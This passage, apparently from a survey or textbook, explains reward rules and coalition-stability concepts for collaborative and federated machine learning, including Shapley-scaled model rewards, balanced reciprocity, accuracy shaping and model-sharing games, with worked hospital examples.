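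In a monotone game, v(N) is at least as large as any v(S), so giving every party the full model always passes this test. Such a game therefore has a stable outcome when the reward can be copied, even if its core is empty when the reward is money. Stability is hard to achieve only when the organiser wants to give better models to the parties that contributed more.

### Sim and colleagues' rule

Sim and colleagues set out seven conditions for rewards in the grand coalition:

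- Non-negativity: no reward is below 0.
- Feasibility: no reward is above v(N).
- Weak efficiency: at least one party receives v(N).
- Individual rationality: each party receives at least v({i}), the value of its own data.
- Fairness: rewards follow contributions, in the sense defined below.
- Stability: every coalition contains a member that would not gain by leaving with it.
- Group welfare: the sum of the rewards is as large as possible.

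Fairness includes the Shapley value's null-player and symmetry conditions and adds two more. First, a party that adds more than another to some coalition, and never adds less, must receive more. Second, if a party's data improve and everything else stays the same, its reward must rise, unless its model was already worth as much as the new v(N).

No rule can satisfy all seven in general, because the largest sum requires giving everyone v(N), including parties that contributed less. Sim and colleagues treat stability as optional and group welfare as a goal that a scheme may only partly reach. Their rule is

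rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ_max)^ρ × v(N)

where φᵢ is party i's Shapley value, φ_max is the largest Shapley value and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the parties choose. At ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. As ρ falls, the smaller rewards rise towards v(N), and at ρ = 0 everyone receives the full model.

The hospitals' Shapley values are 2.58, 2.58 and 3.33. At ρ = 1, C receives the full 8.5, while A and B each receive 0.775 × 8.5 = 6.59. These rewards pass the stability test because 6.59 exceeds both v(A) = 4 and v(AB) = 5, and 8.5 equals v(ABC). Hospital A would like to leave with C, because their joint model is worth 7.5, but C already has a model worth 8.5. The collaboration is therefore stable, although A and B had a reason to leave when the same Shapley values were paid in money.

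Proportional rewards do not always work. In Sim and colleagues' example, party 1's data are worth 7, party 2's are worth 5 and the two together are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. If party 1 receives 8, party 2 receives 3/5 × 8 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it has alone. Party 2's Shapley value is low because its data add only 1 to party 1's, although they are quite good by themselves. To keep party 2, the organiser must choose ρ so that 0.6^ρ × 8 is at least 5, which means

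ρ ≤ log(5/8) / log(3/5) ≈ 0.92.

With more parties, the organiser calculates log(v({i})/v(N)) / log(φᵢ/φ_max) for each party i whose Shapley value is below the maximum, and the smallest result is the highest ρ that satisfies individual rationality. To guarantee stability as well, the organiser replaces v({i}) with the value of the coalition of all parties with Shapley values no larger than i's.

A lower ρ does not reduce anyone's reward, and the party with the largest Shapley value always receives v(N). That party gives up only its lead over the others. Sim and colleagues describe this as a kind of altruism, and suggest that parties may agree on a low ρ if they don't yet know how their contributions compare.

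Chen considers two other responses when proportional rewards are unstable. The organiser can keep the proportional rewards and impose a penalty for leaving, which would have to be at least 0.2 for party 2. Or the organiser can choose the stable rewards that are closest to proportional. This second approach can concentrate the changes on the parties that have a reason to leave, whereas lowering ρ raises every reward between 0 and v(N). But Chen found no obvious way to measure how close rewards are to proportional, and different measures can favour different parties.

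### Making a weaker model

To give A a model worth 6.59, the organiser must train one worse than the best available. Sim and colleagues do this by adding random noise to the other parties' recorded outcomes. The records of the receiving party i stay clean, so it can't improve its reward by training on them again. The model's value ranges from v(N) with no noise to v({i}) with unlimited noise, and a numerical search finds the noise level for any value in between. The organiser could instead train on a subset of the pooled records, but there are exponentially many subsets and perhaps none has exactly the right value.

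The problem of estimating one unknown average, with information gain as the measure, shows how much noise this can take. Suppose party P has six records and party Q has three, each with noise of variance 1, and the prior variance is also 1. P's data are worth 0.973, Q's 0.693 and the pool 1.151. The Shapley values are 0.716 and 0.436, so at ρ = 1, Q should receive a model worth 0.701. If the organiser adds noise of variance η to P's records, Q's model is worth

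½ log(1 + 3 + 6/(1 + η)).

This equals 0.701 when η is about 93, which makes P's records almost useless to Q. At ρ = 0.5, Q's reward is 0.898 and η is about 2, so P's six records are as informative to Q as two clean ones.

Since a party's own records stay clean, the method can't produce a model worth less than v({i}), so it could not give party 2 the reward of 4.8 in the earlier example. The method also weakens the incentive to register under two names. If hospital A submits its data twice, each name has a Shapley value of 1.54 and C's rises to 3.38. The rule then assigns each name 3.88 at ρ = 1, which is less than A's data are worth alone. Two models are not worth twice as much as one, although A might recover some information by combining them if their noise is independent.

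Sim and colleagues tested the scheme on the Friedman function, a standard artificial regression problem. Three parties each had 250 records. Party 1's records covered the whole range of the first input, party 2's only the lower half and party 3's only the upper half. The parties' Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78, which add up to v(N) = 94.59. At ρ = 1, the rule therefore gives parties 1, 2 and 3 models worth 94.6, 80.0 and 84.2, respectively.

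All three rewards were higher than what each party could achieve alone, but they were not stable. Parties 2 and 3 had complementary data and could train a better model as a pair than either received. Stability required lowering ρ until party 3's reward matched the pair's value. Averaged over 20 random draws of the noise, the models' predictions on test data also improved as ρ fell.

A model that scores lower on this measure may not predict noticeably worse. In a test with ten parties at ρ = 0.5, most parties' models predicted almost as well as the best one, probably because the task did not need all the records. Sim and colleagues suggest a larger ρ in such cases if the organiser wants the rewards to differ. The difference between 6.59 and 8.5 matters to a hospital only if it affects predictions for patients.

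Instead of adding noise, a 2024 federated learning method by Wang and colleagues, cited in *CoRe-Fed* (2026), gives participants parts of the shared model according to their contributions. But a part of a network may not have exactly the value that the reward rule requires.

### Equal gains for each pair

Filter and colleagues object that scaled Shapley values can let one party gain much more from another than it gives in return. They propose balanced reciprocity, which requires that for any two members i and j of a coalition, i's reward would fall by as much if j left as j's would if i left. Otherwise, the party that depends less on the other could threaten to leave and demand concessions.

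In the example with values 7, 5 and 8, party 1 receives the full model and so gains 1 from party 2. Party 2 must also gain 1, so it receives a model worth 6. This is more than the 5 it has alone, without any adjustment of ρ.

For larger groups, the organiser starts with single parties and works up to the grand coalition. If hospitals A and B collaborate, each receives 5 and gains 1. If A and C collaborate, A receives 7.5 and gains 3.5, so C receives 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. Likewise, if B and C collaborate, B receives 7.5 and C receives 6.5. When all three collaborate, C receives 8.5, which is 2 more than it would receive without A. A must therefore receive 2 more than it would without C, or 5 + 2 = 7. B also receives 7.

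Filter and colleagues prove that only one set of rewards satisfies balanced reciprocity, weak efficiency and the condition that outsiders receive the value of their own data. These rewards are also stable in every monotone game. To see why, let k be a party that receives v(N). Balanced reciprocity gives any other party i

rᵢ = v(N) − (k's reward without i) + (i's reward without k).

Without i, k's reward can't exceed v(N), so i receives at least as much as it would if k were absent. A coalition that includes k can't make all its members better off, because k already has the full model. If a coalition excludes k, the same reasoning applies to the remaining parties, one of which would receive the full value of their pooled data. Repeating this step eventually reaches a coalition member with no reason to leave.

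Under balanced reciprocity, a party may gain nothing by improving its data, which is a serious drawback if the organiser wants hospitals to keep improving their records. Suppose A's records become more useful to C, so that v(AC) rises from 7.5 to 8 and the other values stay the same. A still receives 7 and C still receives 8.5, but B's reward falls to 6.5. Under Sim and colleagues' rule at ρ = 1, B's reward also falls, from 6.59 to 6.01, but A's rises slightly to 6.63. Filter and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between balanced reciprocity and rewarding improvement, and weaken two of the fairness conditions to allow for it.

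The rule also assumes that equal increases in v are equally useful, so C's improvement from 3 to 6.5 counts as much as A's from 4 to 7.5. If v were accuracy, the last few points might matter more than the first few, and a different scale would change which exchanges count as equal.

### Ratios instead of differences

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* keeps Sim and colleagues' formula for rewards but changes the measure of contribution. It uses the proportional increase in value when party i joins S, v(S ∪ {i})/v(S) − 1, instead of the absolute increase, and averages it over all joining orders. If v(S) is 0, as when a party joins first, the contribution counts as 0. The paper argues that doubling the value of a weak coalition may matter more than adding the same amount to a strong one.

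The paper expects the change to help parties whose absolute contributions are small, but it has the opposite effect in both of the examples above:

| Rule | A and B, each | C | Party 1 (value 7) | Party 2 (value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley, ρ = 0.5 | 7.48 | 8.5 | 8 | 6.20 |
| Balanced reciprocity | 7 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Shapley, ρ = 1 | 6.59 | 8.5 | 8 | 4.80 |
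| Ratio-based, ρ = 1 | 5.44 | 8.5 | 8 | 1.90 |

Party 2 raises party 1's value by a seventh, while party 1 raises party 2's by three-fifths. Neither party gets credit for arriving first, so these two proportions determine the rewards. Party 2's data are worth 5 alone, but this value is used only as the base for measuring party 1's improvement. The organiser would have to reduce ρ to about 0.33 to keep party 2.

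The treatment of zero values causes a worse problem. In the example with a pharmacy and an insurer, the hospital supplies the labels, without which the others' data are worth 0. Whenever the hospital joins, the existing coalition has a value of 0, so the ratio formula gives the hospital no credit. It would receive nothing, while the pharmacy and the insurer would receive the full model. The rule therefore makes sense only if every party's data have some value on their own.

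The ratio-based value is still useful as a theoretical comparison. The paper proves that it meets slightly weaker versions of Sim and colleagues' fairness conditions, so these weaker conditions do not single out the Shapley value. In the classical theory, efficiency, the requirement that rewards add up to v(N), helps determine each party's exact share. Without that requirement, many rules remain possible, and the parties have to choose between them for other reasons.

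### Rewards for joining early

All these rules treat the parties as if they joined at the same time. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator that keeps a collaboration open until the model reaches a target accuracy. They argue that a hospital that joins early should receive more than one that brings equally good data just before the end, because the early hospital risks a long wait for its reward and may encourage others to join.

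Dividing each party's Shapley value by one more than its joining time would be too harsh. In one example, two parties are worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If party 2 joins at time 0 and party 1 at time 4, party 1 is left with 0.1, half of what it has alone.

Chen and colleagues propose two alternatives. One calculates Shapley values separately for each period, using only the parties that have joined by then, and takes a weighted average. It credits a party that has not yet joined with its stand-alone value for that period. The other discounts the Harsanyi dividends, the parts of the total value that arise from particular groups. The later the last member of a group joins, the smaller the group's dividend.

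With equal weights, the averaging method credits both parties in the example with 0.2 for each of the first four periods and 0.5 for the last, an average of 0.26. Chen and colleagues then scale the rewards so that at least one party would have received the full model if everyone had joined at the start. Here this doubles the rewards to 0.52. Party 2 joined on time but loses as much from the delay as party 1, and neither receives the available model, which is worth 1. These rewards fail the stability test because both parties would gain by pooling their data again without the mediator. With more parties, the early ones keep the gains they make from one another, but a late arrival can still reduce their rewards.

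This happened in an experiment with three parties and the Friedman function. Party 1 had slightly more valuable data than party 2 and much more valuable data than party 3. The later party 1 joined, the lower all three parties' rewards were. When the periods were weighted equally, party 1 received less than party 2 if it joined at time 3 or later, but it always received more than party 3.

The methods' guarantees also require a superadditive v, whereas information gain is usually submodular. Chen and colleagues solve this by replacing each coalition's value with the amount that the grand coalition would lose without it, which leaves the Shapley values unchanged. But individual rationality then guarantees each party only its new stand-alone value. In the example with values 7, 5 and 8, party 2 is guaranteed only 8 − 7 = 1, although it can train a model worth 5 on its own.

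### Whether to withhold a free copy

At ρ = 1, the hospitals' models have a total value of 21.7, compared with 25.5 if all three received the full model. Giving A and B the full model would require almost no resources and would leave C's model unchanged. Withholding it may most hurt A's and B's patients, who had no influence over how much data their hospitals contributed.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, accept that, privacy aside, free access gives the greatest benefit once the data exist. They are concerned with how much data the parties will produce if they expect free access. For example, if a law required companies that develop self-driving cars to share their data, each company could save money by driving less and relying on the others' data, and the shared pool might shrink.

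In their model, each party pays a fixed cost for every record and wants the most accurate model for the least cost. Suppose ten identical hospitals can train a model with an accuracy of 95 − 200/√m per cent from m records, a simple case of the learning curve that Karimireddy and colleagues use. Suppose also that a gain of 0.00316 percentage points in accuracy is worth the cost of one record to each hospital. A hospital working alone would collect 1,000 records, because the next one would cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

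If all ten hospitals receive the same model, the same calculation applies to the total. Once the pool has 1,000 records, no hospital gains by adding another. They might contribute 100 each, and the shared model would be no more accurate than one a single hospital would have trained alone. If one hospital had slightly lower costs than the rest, it would supply all 1,000 records and the others none.

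Karimireddy and colleagues respond with accuracy shaping, which makes the accuracy of each party's model depend on its contribution. To obtain as much data as possible, the organiser can offer each hospital the accuracy it could reach alone with 1,000 records, and then just enough extra accuracy to cover the cost of each further record. The hospitals keep adding records until they receive the full model. In this example they stop at about 2,600 each:

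| Arrangement | Records per hospital | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1,000 | 88.7 | 85.5 |
| Equal copies for everyone | 100 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Accuracy shaping for the most data | 2,600 | 93.8 | 85.5 |
| Full copy for at least 464 records | 464 | 92.1 | 90.6 |

The hospitals would prefer equal copies, even though free-riding is a real problem here. Accuracy shaping obtains the most data and gives them the best model, but the cost of the extra records uses up the whole benefit. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that more data will probably benefit society most in the long run. That may be true of cars, where better models could prevent accidents involving people outside the companies, but each case needs its own argument.

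The last row uses a minimum contribution of 464 records. A hospital that supplies at least that many receives the full model, and one that supplies fewer receives only the model it could have trained alone. This minimum gives these ten hospitals the highest net benefit possible with equal contributions. No hospital gains by supplying less, because it would then be no better off than working alone.

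Under this arrangement, everyone receives the full model, and the weaker version serves only as a threat. The mechanism in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) works the same way. A device that contributes too little receives a model no better than its own, but one that meets the target contribution receives the model trained on everyone's data. The organiser can therefore prevent free-riding without handing out degraded models in practice, provided that the parties can meet their targets.

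This makes graded rewards hard to justify for hospitals that already have their records and can agree in advance on what to submit. A minimum contribution would prevent free-riding, and giving every contributor a full copy would then waste nothing. The minimum may have to differ between parties, since a small clinic can't supply as many records as a large hospital, and setting it requires some knowledge of each party's costs. Karimireddy and colleagues show that parties can be given a reason to report those costs truthfully, but this makes the scheme more expensive for the organiser.

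Graded rewards are easier to justify when the organiser can't specify a suitable contribution in advance, or when a major contributor refuses to join on equal terms. Their effectiveness then depends on how well the organiser can control the models. After training, C could easily give A a copy of the full model, perhaps in exchange for something else. The contract would have to forbid this, and the organiser would have to refuse later requests for the better version, even though granting them would make A and B better off without reducing the value of C's model.

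## Grouping parties whose data differ

The case for giving every party a full copy depends on the model being equally useful to all of them. Suppose hospitals A, B and C train one model on all their records, most of which come from A's and B's patients. The model might be right for 90% of A's and B's patients but only 78% of C's, while a model trained on C's records alone is right for 82%. C would do better by staying out, even if A and B can't get a better model any other way. A characteristic function can't show this because it gives the coalition one value instead of one for each member. Averaging the members' accuracies doesn't help, since C's decision depends only on the accuracy for its own patients.

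In a hedonic game, each party cares only about which coalition it belongs to. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, studied people who care about both the goods they receive and the group they are in. A purely hedonic game leaves out the goods. Here, the parties rank coalitions by how well the resulting model works for their own patients. No money changes hands, so an outcome is just a coalition structure.

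### Who can move and who can refuse

A coalition structure is stable if no permitted move would benefit the parties that make it. Definitions of stability differ in which moves they permit:

| Definition | Who can move | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | One party, to work alone | Nobody |
| Nash stability | One party, to work alone or join an existing coalition | Nobody |
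| Individual stability | One party, to work alone or join an existing coalition | Any member of the coalition it wants to join |
| Core stability | Any group of parties, to form a new coalition | Any member of the new coalition |

Under all four, a party can leave without the consent of those it leaves behind, even if its departure harms them.

Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, describe how the definitions are related. Every Nash-stable structure is individually stable, because a veto only removes possible moves. Neither core stability nor Nash stability implies the other. If three parties gain only when all three pool their data, and any pair does worse than its members would alone, complete separation is Nash-stable because no party gains by moving on its own. It is not core-stable, because all three would gain by moving together.

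In the opposite case, Q's data improve P's model, but P's data make Q's model worse. Complete separation is core-stable because Q will not agree to a joint coalition. It is not Nash-stable, since P would join Q if Q could not refuse. Q would then leave and P would follow, so the game has no Nash-stable structure. For data sharing, individual stability is usually more realistic than Nash stability, since a hospital can normally refuse to train a model with a newcomer.

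Even a veto does not guarantee stability. Suppose each of three parties prefers any pair to working alone, and prefers working alone to a group of three. A's favourite partner is B, B's is C and C's is A. If A and B pair up, B will leave to join C, who accepts because C would otherwise be alone. C will then leave B for A, and A will leave C for B. Individual rationality is the only one of the stability definitions that any structure here can satisfy.

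### Less noise but more bias

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) derives the parties' preferences from a statistical problem. Each hospital wants to estimate an average for its own patients, such as the mean recovery time after an operation. Hospital j has nⱼ samples, which vary around its true mean with variance μ on average. The true means differ between hospitals, with variance σ². A coalition averages its members' estimates, weighted by sample size, and every member uses the result. Donahue and Kleinberg call this uniform federation.

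Let n_S be the total number of samples in coalition S. Hospital j's expected squared error is

errⱼ(S) = μ / n_S + σ² × [ Σ nᵢ² + (n_S − nⱼ)² ] / n_S²

where the sum runs over the other members of S.

The first term comes from noise and falls as the coalition pools more samples. The second comes from the bias of using other hospitals' patients. The shared estimate gives hospital i a weight of wᵢ = nᵢ/n_S, so its bias for hospital j is the sum of wᵢ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the true means. These means vary independently with variance σ², so the other hospitals' means contribute σ² times the sum of their squared weights, and hospital j's own mean contributes σ² times the square of the other hospitals' total weight.

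Donahue and Kleinberg calculate several examples with μ = 10 and σ² = 1. Two hospitals with 5 samples each have an error of 10/5 = 2 alone. Together, each has an error of 10/10 + (25 + 25)/100 = 1.5. The same formula gives the rest of the table, which lists the errors of hospitals 1, 2 and 3 in order:

| Samples | All alone | 1 and 2 together | 2 and 3 together | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
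| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 2, 1.72, 0.39 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

With 5 samples each, all three hospitals do best in the grand coalition, so no other structure is stable. With 25 each, they all do best alone.

When the hospitals have 5, 5 and 25 samples, they disagree about whom to join. The large hospital would prefer to join one small hospital, which would cut its error from 0.4 to 0.39. But 25 of the pair's 30 samples would come from the large hospital, and the small partner's error would be 1.72, compared with 1.5 if it joined the other small hospital. The small hospitals therefore pair up, and neither they nor the large hospital would gain from a coalition of all three. The small pair with the large hospital alone is the only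 core-stable or individually stable structure.

The change from joining to staying alone comes at 10 samples. If M hospitals have n samples each, the formula simplifies to

err = σ² + (μ/n − σ²) / M.

As M grows, the error moves from μ/n, its value for a hospital working alone, towards σ². Pooling therefore helps if μ/n is greater than σ², which happens when each hospital has fewer than μ/σ² = 10 samples. With exactly 10 samples each, the error is 1 in every coalition, so the hospitals have no preference among them.

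The same threshold determines which structures are core-stable in some cases where hospitals have different numbers of samples. Complete separation is the only core-stable structure if every hospital has more samples than the threshold, and the grand coalition is core-stable if every hospital is at or below it. When hospitals have one of two sample sizes, one above the threshold and one below, Donahue and Kleinberg give an efficient method that always finds an individually stable structure, though it may not be core-stable. The results also apply approximately to linear regression when each hospital has many more samples than there are variables.

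These errors are averages, and a particular hospital's error may be much larger. Suppose the true means of two hospitals with 5 samples each differ by d. Their shared estimate has an expected error of 1 + d²/4, so pooling increases their error if d is greater than 2. If the true means are normally distributed with variance 1, this happens to about one pair in six. The hospitals pool anyway because in this model they do not know how unusual their patients are.

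### Adjusting the model for each party

The large hospital's influence is a problem for its partner because both must use the same estimate. Donahue and Kleinberg also consider two forms of personalisation. In coarse-grained federation, each hospital can mix the shared estimate with its own in any proportion. In fine-grained federation, it receives every other member's estimate and can weight each one separately.

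Their example has three hospitals with 30 samples each and one with 300, all above the threshold of 10. With one estimate for everyone, all four would stay alone. With personalisation, their errors are:

| Arrangement | Each smaller hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Three smaller hospitals together, either form | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All together, coarse-grained | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
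| All together, fine-grained | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

In coarse-grained federation, no hospital would leave the grand coalition to work alone, because each can always benefit from giving the shared estimate some weight. But the three smaller hospitals would gain slightly by leaving together, so the grand coalition is not core-stable. If all hospitals had the same number of samples, the grand coalition would be the only core-stable structure, whatever that number was.

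In fine-grained federation, the grand coalition is best for everyone. A hospital can give another's estimate a weight of zero, so an extra member can't do harm.

The coarse-grained version falls short because it gives the large hospital too much weight relative to the other smaller hospitals. The best weights for a smaller hospital are about 81% on its own estimate, 6% on each of the other smaller hospitals' and 7.5% on the large one's. The large hospital has ten times as many samples, but extra samples only make the estimate of its own mean more precise, and that mean may still differ from the smaller hospital's. In the shared estimate, the large hospital has ten times the weight of each smaller one, and mixing in a smaller hospital's own estimate doesn't change the large hospital's weight relative to the others.

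Fine-grained federation also removes a reason to misreport. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) points out that parties with different means want to pull a shared estimate towards their own. Suppose two hospitals with 5 samples each measure averages of 12 and 9, again with μ = 10 and σ² = 1. The shared estimate is 10.5, but the first hospital's best estimate is 11, which gives its own data two-thirds of the weight. If it knows the other's average, it can report 13 to make the shared estimate 11. This strategy lowers its expected error from 1.5 to 1.33 and raises the other's from 1.5 to 2, which is no better than working alone. If each hospital could choose its own weights, the first could use 11 without misreporting.

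Once every party has its own model, fixed coalitions may be unnecessary. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) describes a method in which each party rechooses its collaborators at every training step, according to whether their updates would improve its own model. The method does not assume that the parties fall into natural groups, but it needs good estimates of the updates and assumes that every party takes part in every round. In a hospital consortium, legal agreements may also make it impractical to change partners repeatedly.

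### How much stability can cost

A stable structure may not give the lowest overall error. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, return to uniform federation and measure overall error as the sum of the parties' errors, each weighted by that party's number of samples. They prove that a procedure based on party size minimises this sum. It starts with the smallest party and adds the others to its coalition in order of size, until the next one would do worse by joining than alone. That party and all the larger ones stay alone.

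In their example, three hospitals have 1, 8 and 15 samples, and μ and σ² are still 10 and 1. The last two columns show the average error weighted by samples and the average with equal weight on each hospital:

| Arrangement | 1 sample | 8 samples | 15 samples | Average by samples | Average by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 1.250 | 3.97 |
| 1 with 8 | 2.69 | 1.14 | 0.667 | 0.907 | 1.50 |
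| 1 with 15 | 2.38 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 0.911 | 1.42 |
| All together | 1.83 | 1.25 | 0.670 | 0.913 | 1.25 |

The procedure groups the hospitals with 1 and 8 samples together. But the smallest hospital would prefer to join the largest, which would accept it because the move would lower both their errors. The resulting structure is the only individually stable one, and its weighted error is about 0.4% above the minimum.

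The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst stable structure's error to the lowest error any structure can achieve. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that in this model the worst individually stable structure has at most 9 times the minimum weighted error. No party in a stable structure has a higher error than it would alone, and no coalition can reduce the error of a party with at least (μ + σ²)/(2σ²) samples by more than half. Such a party's error in a stable structure is therefore at most twice the lowest it could have in any coalition. With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, this applies to every party with at least 6 samples. The general bound is higher because parties with very few samples can gain much more from pooling. If every party has at least μ/σ² samples, every stable structure is optimal.

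A bound of 9 is an improvement on the two obvious alternatives, neither of which has a bound. Keeping all the hospitals apart can be arbitrarily worse than the best structure when there are many of them, with very noisy data and similar patients. Putting them all together can also be arbitrarily worse than the best structure if they have plenty of data and their patients differ.

The best arrangement also depends on the choice of weights. If each hospital counts equally, the grand coalition is best in the example, with an average error of 1.25, and the structure described as optimal has a higher average error than the stable one. A health authority concerned about small hospitals might therefore want the grand coalition, although the hospitals with 8 and 15 samples would each do slightly better alone.

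### Grouping by similarity

Clustered federated learning trains a separate model for each group of parties. Many methods form the groups by comparing the parties' models. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026), for example, treats each party's model as an opinion and combines only compatible ones. Such methods can find parties with similar data, but they do not check whether each party wants to join its group. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 samples, the large hospital stays out because it has more samples than the others, and it might stay out even if its patients were typical.

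Some methods describe the grouping as a game but still serve the organiser's aims. In *FedCure* (2025), a party changes coalition if the move reduces an average measure of divergence in the data. The resulting structure is stable in the sense that no further move improves the measure, but a party might still be better off in another coalition.

*DualGFL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the parties' preferences, which depend on their expected pay and costs. The coalitions then bid to take part in training. The central server looks for a Pareto-optimal structure, one in which no party can do better without making another worse off. Such a structure may still be unstable, because a party may gain by moving to another coalition even if the move harms the partner it leaves.

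### Payments between unlike parties

Payments could in principle compensate parties for joining a group that suits others better. But Shapley payments can leave a party worse off than it would be alone, as happened to hospitals A and B. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) give each pair of parties a weight for how useful one's data are to the other. In a simple case of their formula, a model is worth 1 − 1/(1 + d) to a party, where d is the amount of data used to train the model, weighted by usefulness to that party.

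Suppose P has 1 unit of data and Q has 3. Q's data are fully useful to P, while P's are half as useful to Q as Q's own. P's model is worth 0.5 if P works alone and 0.8 if they pool their data. Under the Shapley scheme, P must pay Q 0.344 for the better model, which leaves P with 0.456, less than it would have alone, even though its data help Q. The scheme calculates what Q's data would be worth to P before P joins, so P gets little credit for its own data when it joins after Q.

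Alkarmi and colleagues compare this scheme with one that charges each party according to its benefit from the pool and reimburses its costs. Under mild conditions, no party does worse under the alternative than it would alone, provided that no party's data harm another's model. The alternative also requires each party's data to be useful to at least three parties, including the owner.

Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, designs payments to make the grouping stable. A coordinator earns money from each coalition's model and pays the members. For every pair of parties i and j, it sets an amount pᵢⱼ, which is positive if they work well together and negative if they do not. When the two are in the same coalition, each receives this amount on top of its costs. A party's gain is the sum of these amounts over its partners, and a party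 that works alone gets 0.

To see why this leads to a stable structure, let Φ be the sum of pᵢⱼ over all pairs that share a coalition. If party i moves, only the pairs that include i change, so Φ changes by exactly i's gain. A function with this property is called an exact potential. Every move that benefits the mover raises Φ, so the parties never return to an earlier structure. Because there are finitely many structures, the moves eventually stop at one that is Nash-stable. Aziz and Brandl credit Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, with showing that such preferences always allow a Nash-stable structure. The two members of a pair must receive the same amount, since otherwise P could keep following Q as in the earlier example.

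In the three-hospital example, A and B lose 3 by merging, while either gains 0.5 by merging with C. If the coordinator sets p = 0.25 for each pair that includes C and p = −1.75 for A and B, then A gets 0.25 − 1.75 = −1.5 in the grand coalition relative to working alone. A therefore leaves, which raises Φ by 1.5, from −1.25 to 0.25. B and C stay together and get 0.25 each, and no hospital can gain by moving.

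The amount for A and B is −1.75 instead of −1.5 because a coalition's members can't receive more in total than the coalition makes. The grand coalition makes 2.5 less than the three hospitals would make separately, and with −1.75 its members also receive 2.5 less in total. In the earlier core calculation, competition between A and B gave C the whole gain of 0.5. Here A can't outbid B, because the coordinator sets the payments.

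Payments that stay within budget can still produce poor groups. In one of Hasan's constructions, two parties are worth ½ each alone and any larger amount together, say 10. If the coordinator sets p = −1, they stay apart and produce 1 in total. This arrangement is stable and within budget, but it produces 9 less than the parties would together.

### An experiment with image data

Hasan tested the payments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. Hasan randomly divided the data among four parties five times, so that each party had a different amount and mix of photographs. Four parties can form 15 coalitions and 15 coalition structures, so Hasan could train a model for every coalition and check every structure. The value of a coalition was its members' benefit from an accurate model, minus computing and communication costs.

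The pairwise payments led to the structure with the highest total value in all five cases. The average totals were:

| Method | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Pairwise payments | 20.7 |
| Everyone alone | 20.1 |
| IFCA, a standard clustering method | 18.2 |
| Everyone together | 15.3 |

Hasan compared this with an equal split of each coalition's value among its members. In three of the five cases, equal sharing had no Nash-stable structure and the parties kept moving in cycles. For example, suppose P is worth 4 alone, Q is worth 2 alone, and the two are worth 5 together. Q gains by joining P, since half of 5 is more than 2, but P then gains by leaving, and Q gains by following. The cycle depends on P being unable to refuse Q, so equal sharing may work better when members can veto new entrants.

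The success of the pairwise payments is less impressive than it appears, because they had to prevent bad mergers more often than encourage good ones. In three cases the best structure was every party working alone, and in the other two it was one pair and two single parties. The payments also left most of the money with the coordinator, because a party that works alone is paid only its costs. The coordinator kept the entire surplus in three cases, and 92% and 96% of it in the other two. A hospital that could earn money from its own model would not accept this. Hasan's model can include such outside earnings, but they reduce the amount available for payments.

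Higher payments reduced the coordinator's share to a little over half in the two cases with a pair, but in one of these they also led to a different stable structure, with a total about 15% below the best. The results were also worse when accuracy was worth only a fifth as much. In two cases, one party then had a negative value by itself, which the scheme does not allow. In the other three, even the best stable structure had a total 4% to 23% below the highest possible.

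The experiment also casts doubt on grouping parties by similarity. Hasan estimated which pairs would benefit from working together and checked the estimates against 20 further training runs per coalition. Estimates based on the accuracy of jointly trained models correctly predicted whether a pair would benefit for 27 of the 30 pairs. Estimates based on the similarity of the parties' gradients, the directions in which their data would change a model, were right for only 18 pairs, and all 12 errors predicted a benefit where there was none.

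### Choosing a privacy level on joining

Parties can also differ in how much they mind sharing data. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026), each party decides whether to join a coalition and how much random noise to add to its data. The noise provides differential privacy, a standard that limits how much anyone can learn about a party from the published result. A smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise and stronger protection.

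Each party has one measurement and wants to estimate the average of a common population. If k parties join, the burden on party i is

σ²/k + (2/k²) × Σ 1/εⱼ² + cᵢ f(k) εᵢ

where σ² is now the variance of the measurements, and the sum runs over all k members. The first two terms are the error of the shared estimate. The last is party i's privacy cost, which depends on its concern for privacy, cᵢ, and on the size of the coalition. A party that stays out has a burden of σ².

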